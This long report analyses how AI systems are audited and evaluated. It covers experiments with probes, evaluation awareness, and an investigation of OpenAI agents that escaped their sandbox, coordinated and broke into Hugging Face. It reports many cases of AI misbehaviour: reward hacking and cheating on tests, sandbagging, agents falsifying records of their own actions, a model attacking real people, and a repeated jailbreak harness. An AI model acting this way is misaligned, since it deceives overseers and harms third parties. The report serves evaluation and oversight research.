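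The researchers trained probes with every combination of these resources, 64 times each, on three tasks. They then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. Where a line slopes, an auditor can use less of one resource and more of another without changing performance.

| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated responses | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
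| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Mean absolute error | AUC | AUC |

#### Fairness

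The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 0.10. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the probe's estimates and the true gap. In this example, an error of 0.05 would be half the gap.

More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the main limit is how many outputs the auditor has. An audit like New York's would therefore gain more from additional applicants' records than from inspecting the vendor's software.

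The benefit of computing power may be partly due to the method, because a probe must learn from examples how to estimate a gap. An auditor with enough records can calculate the gap by subtracting one average from the other.

#### Manipulated responses

In the second task, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input from the one the auditor submitted. For example, an auditor might submit the details of a woman whom a hiring model would reject. The developer finds a similar applicant whom the model accepts and returns that result instead.

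When the probe saw only the final answer, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the AUC rose by 0.08 when the probe could see the score behind the answer and by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

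Even with these gains, the average AUC is only about 0.69, although that average includes some very poorly equipped probes. Cheating was also easier to detect when the developer did it less carefully. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers chose each substitute only for its similarity to the original input. This tended to produce borderline cases with scores close to zero, so the cheating could be detected almost perfectly from the score alone.

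The experiment assumes that the developer sends the real activations for the substitute input. A developer willing to fake answers might fake activations too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer, but an auditor would need a good probe and many samples to catch it.

#### Lies

The third task used existing transcripts in which language models had answered true-or-false questions. Some of the models were instructed to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the instruction.

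Giving probes access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised their AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another.

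Goyal and colleagues also tested the same probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, and the results were much worse. In one kind, the model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gave such a user a different answer from its usual one, and in a third it misdescribed its own character. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

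More access sometimes made the probes perform worse. When a model had given a different answer to a user with a harmful purpose, the probes did best with word probabilities and slightly worse with access to hidden layers as well. On two of the language models, they did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts also tended to reduce the AUC on unfamiliar lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average for probes with access to hidden layers.

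The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself, much as the lung system had learned to recognise chest drains. An auditor who tested such a probe only on the kinds of lies it was trained on would think it nearly perfect. Testing it on other kinds of lies would reveal the problem.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is not enough for a rigorous audit. Modern AI systems accept too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets often miss failures such as backdoors, which a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can't rely on language models to explain themselves, because their explanations often don't match how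 they reached their answers.

White-box access helps an auditor get around these problems. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a bad output, instead of finding them by trial and error. Retraining can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Outside-the-box access helps an auditor trace a fault to the data or decisions that produced it. For example, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that screening the training data flagged a narrowly triggered loyalty. Black-box tests caught it only when the auditor knew whom the model served, and even then rarely.

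The experiments support Casper and colleagues on some faults but not others. An auditor who saw only the final answers could not expose a developer who swapped inputs, no matter how many queries the auditor ran. Retraining restored the abilities of sandbagging models, which prompting could not do reliably. But queries were enough to audit the stroke models, and access to hidden layers improved the fairness estimates only slightly. In the benchmark of 56 models, the agent did best with black-box tools.

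These last results challenge only part of the case for white-box access, because the highest level of access Goyal and colleagues studied was reading activations. They did not test retraining a model, using its weights to calculate attacks or searching its training data, which are among the main advantages Casper and colleagues describe. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their results show only what their own probes achieved, and that other methods might do better with the same resources.

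A law that required the same access for every audit would therefore require too much in some cases and too little in others. It makes more sense to set the level of access according to the fault the auditor is looking for. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, and the experiments support this. A clean report from an auditor who saw only the answers would mean very little if the worry was that the company had tampered with those answers.

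#### Why companies refuse

According to Goyal and colleagues, companies resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets and personal or other sensitive information. Even black-box access carries some risk, because outsiders have used queries to work out details of a model's design, extract parts of its training data, train cheaper imitations and find ways past its safeguards.

These risks are real, but companies already accept many of them when they sell the same kind of access to the public. The additional danger comes mainly from access to weights, training data and internal documents. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of a leak small. They also note that companies have lobbied for limits on auditors' access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance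 than access to its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's hidden layers could negotiate with auditors, offering more queries or computing power instead. For familiar lies this would nearly work, since 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers were almost as good as 100 with one hidden layer. But extra queries would be worthless to an auditor who suspected manipulated responses and could see only the final answers.

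### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. Auditors in these games also expect to find a flaw, and sometimes know what kind.

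Other differences could make planted flaws harder to find. The UK institute's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they did not have to reason about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which the planted sandbaggers could not do. The saboteurs in Anthropic's game also had no training in recognising tests, although some released models recognise them.

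Red teams can also plant only the faults they think of. Nobody designed the hip-fracture detector to fail on patients with Paget's disease, and a game based on common types of fracture would not have included that failure. An auditor may also be penalised in a benchmark for finding a natural fault. Llama 3.3 70B already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, and they did not remove all of them. If the agent reported one of these quirks and missed the planted behaviour, the attempt counted as a failure.

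## Outside tests of frontier models before release: where automatic scores misled

Outside groups test some of the most capable AI models in the weeks before release. Unlike the organisers of an auditing game, they have no list of the model's faults, so nobody can count the ones they miss. Many of these tests measure what a model can do, such as write software or break into computers, and a program does most of the scoring. In several recent cases, people who read the models' work found that the scores were misleading.

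### How METR tests a model

METR has described its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) also published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested before release. The main steps are:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about risks.
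2. The evaluator chooses the tasks. METR has more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the model has succeeded.
3. The evaluator connects the model to a harness, the software that lets it use tools, run code and keep track of its work. METR tries out the harness on a small set of practice tasks and fixes problems that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons.
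4. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. These 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because a task or the software breaks.
5. Staff review the results. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others, and several reviewers check the flagged runs and correct the scores.
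6. The evaluator writes a report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the one on GPT-5.6 Sol.

All this takes METR at least one to two weeks, which is much of the time that outside evaluators usually get before a launch.

METR understood OpenAI's review to be a check for confidential information, and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Developers can also decline to take part. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute's testers.

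### What the hours measure

METR's main result is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so a model with a six-hour horizon may finish a six-hour task much faster. To measure task lengths, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

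Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. It will succeed on 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds reach 99 to 1, a 99% success rate, only when tasks are about five minutes long. A model with a long time horizon may therefore still fail fairly often on much shorter work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

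The 50% success rate is also an average over different kinds of task. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone doesn't show which tasks belong to which group.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

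### Successes that came from cheating

Automatic scoring at first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

A few disqualified runs can do this. Suppose a model attempts 30 tasks of about 13 hours each and appears to succeed on 15, so its horizon is 13 hours. If reviewers disqualify five of those successes, it has 10 successes and 20 failures, and its odds of success have halved from 1:1 to 1:2. If its odds halve at other task lengths too, the curve in the earlier example crosses 50% at six and a half hours.

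Human review could not produce a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies each one to an imaginary model that makes ten attempts at a task, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three attempts at cheating.

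| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Imaginary model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 40% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 57% |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | 70% |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate what a model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts would be fair if models cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, but that seems unlikely. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, although METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

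METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but it depended partly on the developer's own results, and a trend is weak evidence of whether a particular model has departed from it.

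Seven months earlier, METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That interval was already wide, but it was entirely within the range that METR's tasks could measure.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked, from more than one developer, tried to cheat at least some of the time. The tests required models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that the details of a model's training matter more than its general ability.

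AISI had set up one of the tasks incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A program that recorded only whether the model found the string would have reported an ordinary failure.

### How much the model may spend

An evaluator can also get a misleadingly low score by stopping too soon. According to OpenAI, raising each model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million in one of AISI's cyber evaluations improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A reviewer could read every transcript from the 10-million-token test, find nothing wrong, and still underestimate what the models could do.

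OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance at a given budget, or as a lower bound, and reporting the expected cost of each success where possible. For example, if an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing a success. An attacker who keeps trying would pay an average of $2,500 for one, which many criminals could afford.

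The harness can matter as much as the budget. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when its harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as a run gets longer. AISI's specialists tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, one attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern even after the model blocked a request. An evaluator who typed in requests one at a time could easily have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger.

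More effort can make an evaluation less useful. An evaluator who assumes an attacker has an unrealistic budget will exaggerate the danger, and one who tunes the harness separately for each model can't easily compare them. METR uses a small set of standard harnesses to keep results comparable, and it retested models when it changed its software. The best setup therefore depends on whether the audit is meant to rank models or to find out how dangerous one could be.

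Developers usually know best how to get good results from their own models. OpenAI advises outside evaluators on this and asks them to run at least one test with Codex. The advice is useful, but an evaluator who relies on it can't be sure of having found the most the model can do.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Human graders can also find differences between models that automatic scores don't show. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied in November 2026. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch tested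 models that were already public, but an auditor who relied on benchmarks before release could miss the same differences.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which graders judged models' work by criteria they would also apply to an employee's. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easier criteria, so the score doesn't show that they did 65% of the job.

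In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the report contained a clear finding supported by data might have given it full marks. To catch the error, the grader had to know that an experiment can fail in this way.

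Hand grading also has weaknesses. The earlier round used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was about as small, two or three tasks could account for most of the 17 points. The criteria also reflect Epoch's preferences, including its style of graphic design. So the comparison is good evidence that the index leaves something out, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

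Other evaluators give no partial credit. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work on freelance projects with a professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, passed on 15.8% of projects. The best model passed on only 2.5% when the index began. This measure may be more useful to a company that wants to hand over a whole project, though it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a useless result.

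### Models that recognise a test

People can correct a score if the model's work shows what went wrong. Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, because if a model behaves well only when a task looks like a test, its test transcripts will look fine.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI reports that the figure in counterfactual samples was 0%.

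The contrast suggests that the threat itself revealed to the model that it was being tested. So in about half the samples, the model behaved well when it had some reason to think its honesty was being tested. The other half are more reassuring, because the model did well in those too, but its written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its answers.

The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned far less often that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so, which there is some evidence that models can do. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a version of Anthropic's Mythos that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. Researchers found this by examining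 the model's internals. The post also reports that Apollo found so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

By late 2026, evaluation awareness had become almost universal in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's audit used a stricter measure, which counted a conversation only if the model's internal state suggested that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

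cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap. If the model is slightly more polite when it suspects a test, an auditor can mostly ignore the 43%, but if it refrains from sabotage only then, the audit is almost worthless.

#### Why good behaviour counts for less

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 runs could reveal misbehaviour. The upper limit then rises to 7.5%. This assumption is pessimistic, since many models probably behave much the same whether or not they suspect a test. But the auditor usually can't tell how pessimistic it is, and can't identify the 40 useful runs if the model's output doesn't show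 when it suspects a test.

In one study, AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research without prompting. When it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned that models are increasingly aware of being evaluated, which could make the results of both tests look better than the models' ordinary behaviour.

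Bad behaviour during a test is still strong evidence, because a model that wrongly believes its targets are simulated in a test could make the same mistake at work. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

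Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could be due to better training or to greater awareness of being tested. Either would raise scores, so more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

#### Would it help to sample real use?

Transluce reported in August 2026 that models also adapt to who they think is asking. An auditor who writes like a safety researcher may therefore see behaviour that a teenager or a hospital clerk would not. Auditors can pose as different users, but they have to guess which details about the user matter.

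Evaluators can instead use real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI by replacing the last reply in old chats with one from a new model. Real conversations should contain fewer signs of a test, and they represent what people actually ask, so they are probably better than artificial questions for studying common misbehaviour.

Testing with real conversations is much less useful for rare and severe failures, because few ordinary users give a model the chance to sabotage a safety project. The auditor has to construct that chance, and the model is likely to recognise such an opportunity for serious wrongdoing as a test. Real conversations also belong to the developer, and releasing them to outsiders raises privacy problems. An auditor would do best to use both methods and report the results separately, since a good result on ordinary conversations is little evidence of how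 the model would behave in highly unusual ones.

### What reading transcripts cannot fix

Expert readers corrected GPT-5.4's score because the cheating was visible. They could also see GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but they couldn't work out from the transcripts how well the model would have done without cheating. To learn that, METR would have needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, or a model that didn't try to cheat.

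Readers also depend on what the model writes down. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action AISI classed as cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes seem to have sincerely misunderstood the rules.

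AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and believes no model has cheated successfully in them. This is evidence against clumsy cheating, but AISI would believe the same thing if a model had cheated too skilfully for the reviewers to notice.

METR thought that because OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious cheating and concealment, the company would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference is weak, since a model that pursued power systematically would have more reason to hide it than one that cheated on a coding test. METR partly recognises this problem, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

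Test records may also become less trustworthy. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug their own evaluation software. A misaligned model could sabotage the tests while doing this work, and an expert reading the transcripts would be relying on a record the model had helped to produce. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

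More reading time would help with some of this, but AISI worries that faster releases will leave evaluators with less. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test can't show whether models are just getting better at evading a company's monitoring, however carefully evaluators read. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, including records of what its models do when the company itself uses them.

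## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI gave three outside researchers some access of this kind in July and August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. Unlike an evaluator testing a new model, they knew from the start that a serious failure had occurred, and they had to find out how the agents had behaved and why.

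OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some found ways to get online and exchange messages, and hundreds then worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, traced the attack to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had spoiled METR's measurements, played a smaller part.

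### The terms of access

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) set out to answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the last, which was fair but also convenient, since the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the test. The answer was yes, partly because roughly a third of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way.

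Under the agreement, the researchers could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and agents gained control of some of the company's research computers on 19 July. The researchers therefore examined about one week of an episode that lasted nearly ten weeks.

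The outside investigators also couldn't query the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been sensible security, but it ruled out experiments such as replacing an impossible exercise with a solvable one to see whether the agent still cheated. The investigators could only read records of what had happened, which are weaker evidence of the cause.

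The access was otherwise generous. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board containing over 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It cut details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust them on this, but the statement is much better than silence, because the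 researchers would have had to lie to hide an important cut.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI had disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The outside report added that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by the wrong method. This corrected OpenAI's first account, in which the models attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test. Early coverage, such as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, had followed that account. The agents had in fact worked out how to produce the answers within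 hours of finding each other. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

Locking the answers away would not have stopped agents that already had them. Removing the impossible exercises might have helped more, since OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board came from the 22% that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI published its account on the same day as the outsiders' report and drew partly on their work. It also describes the agents' concern with the scorer, but still calls searching for solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

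The researchers also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification. This affects every audit that relies on transcripts. For example, people had corrected GPT-5.4's score by reading what it did, which works only if the record is true.

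The researchers also searched for agents that tried to warn a human about the hacking. They found none, though between three and six agents considered it.

### How two return visits improved the evidence

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but then invited the researchers back twice. Their report would have been much worse without the extra visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could establish |
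|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The main kinds of message, and that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read which messages, how the large projects developed, and that agents had falsified records |

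OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Financial auditors do something similar when they pick deliveries from a warehouse and look for them in the accounts. The check takes little effort and can expose gaps that even a careful reading of the supplied records would miss.

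For the researchers' last visit, OpenAI assembled a new collection with a simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had used the main message board. The researchers repeated their check and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in that collection, far more than the earlier 30%. With a sample of that size, the true share could still be as low as about 95%, and agents that communicated only by other routes would be missed.

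The extra records also corrected a basic misunderstanding. The researchers had thought that the word PHASEONE, which appeared often on the message board, referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had given out hundreds of assignments.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, but it did not offer the fuller records at once. On 3 August the researchers had sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data, and OpenAI chose to proceed without that data because collecting it would take too long. It supplied most of the data after the researchers' second draft described the gap. The prospect of their publishing that caveat may have improved the evidence as much as the original agreement did.

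### When a model reads evidence about itself

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens. If each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. Three people working 12-hour days for six days could have read about four transcripts.

The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. Copies of the model searched for 12 kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the researchers to inspect and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could, but for three of the 12 searches they did not have time to read or use much of the final analysis.

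One copy of the model overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The copy that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, reviewing the same case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved the change.

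GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

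This problem affects some findings more than others. The message count came largely from simple text searches, which another researcher with the data could repeat. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automatic checks, depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading. That finding is among the most reassuring in the report but also among the least secure, and an earlier search for deception had already missed the falsified records.

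OpenAI's researchers had the same impression that the agents seldom tried to deceive people. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they would have missed the same evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard formula to this problem. Suppose that checker A misses a fault with probability pA, checker B misses it with probability pB, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

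pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

If each checker misses 10% of faults, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. When the misses are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and only 1% of faults get past both checkers. When ρ is 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. When ρ is 1, both checkers miss the same 10%, so the second catches no fault that the first missed.

Running more copies of the same model helps little. If every pair of checkers has a correlation of ρ, n of them are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth about 1.8 independent checkers, and a million are worth fewer than two.

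Nobody has measured the correlation in this case, and it probably differs from one fault to another. Two copies of a model might both be good at noticing a stolen password but both believe an excuse they would have made themselves. The formula also doesn't explain why a checker misses a fault. A model that deliberately covered for its copies might do well on a practice set of ordinary faults and then fail to report the ones that mattered most.

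Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade. Because GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of its own copies, the investigation would presumably have scored 0 for shared technology, and so 0 overall, however independent METR was. That would be too harsh for the whole investigation, but it seems about right for a conclusion that rests only on the model's reading. Grading each conclusion separately would be more informative.

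A second reading by another company's model would probably have reduced the overlap, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to show a competitor's system its agents' raw reasoning. People could also read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full. The researchers read some random excerpts themselves, but a deception that unfolds over several million tokens might not be visible in an excerpt.

### Invited guests and accident investigators

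METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that such considerations influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also adjusted emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their substantive claims and their answers to the seven questions.

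The outside investigators deserve credit for the admission, and their report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. But readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if written by someone who didn't need OpenAI to invite them back. Defending the conclusions doesn't settle this, because emphasis affects what people remember. OpenAI also saw several drafts of the outsiders' report before publishing its own, while the outsiders did not see OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check it.

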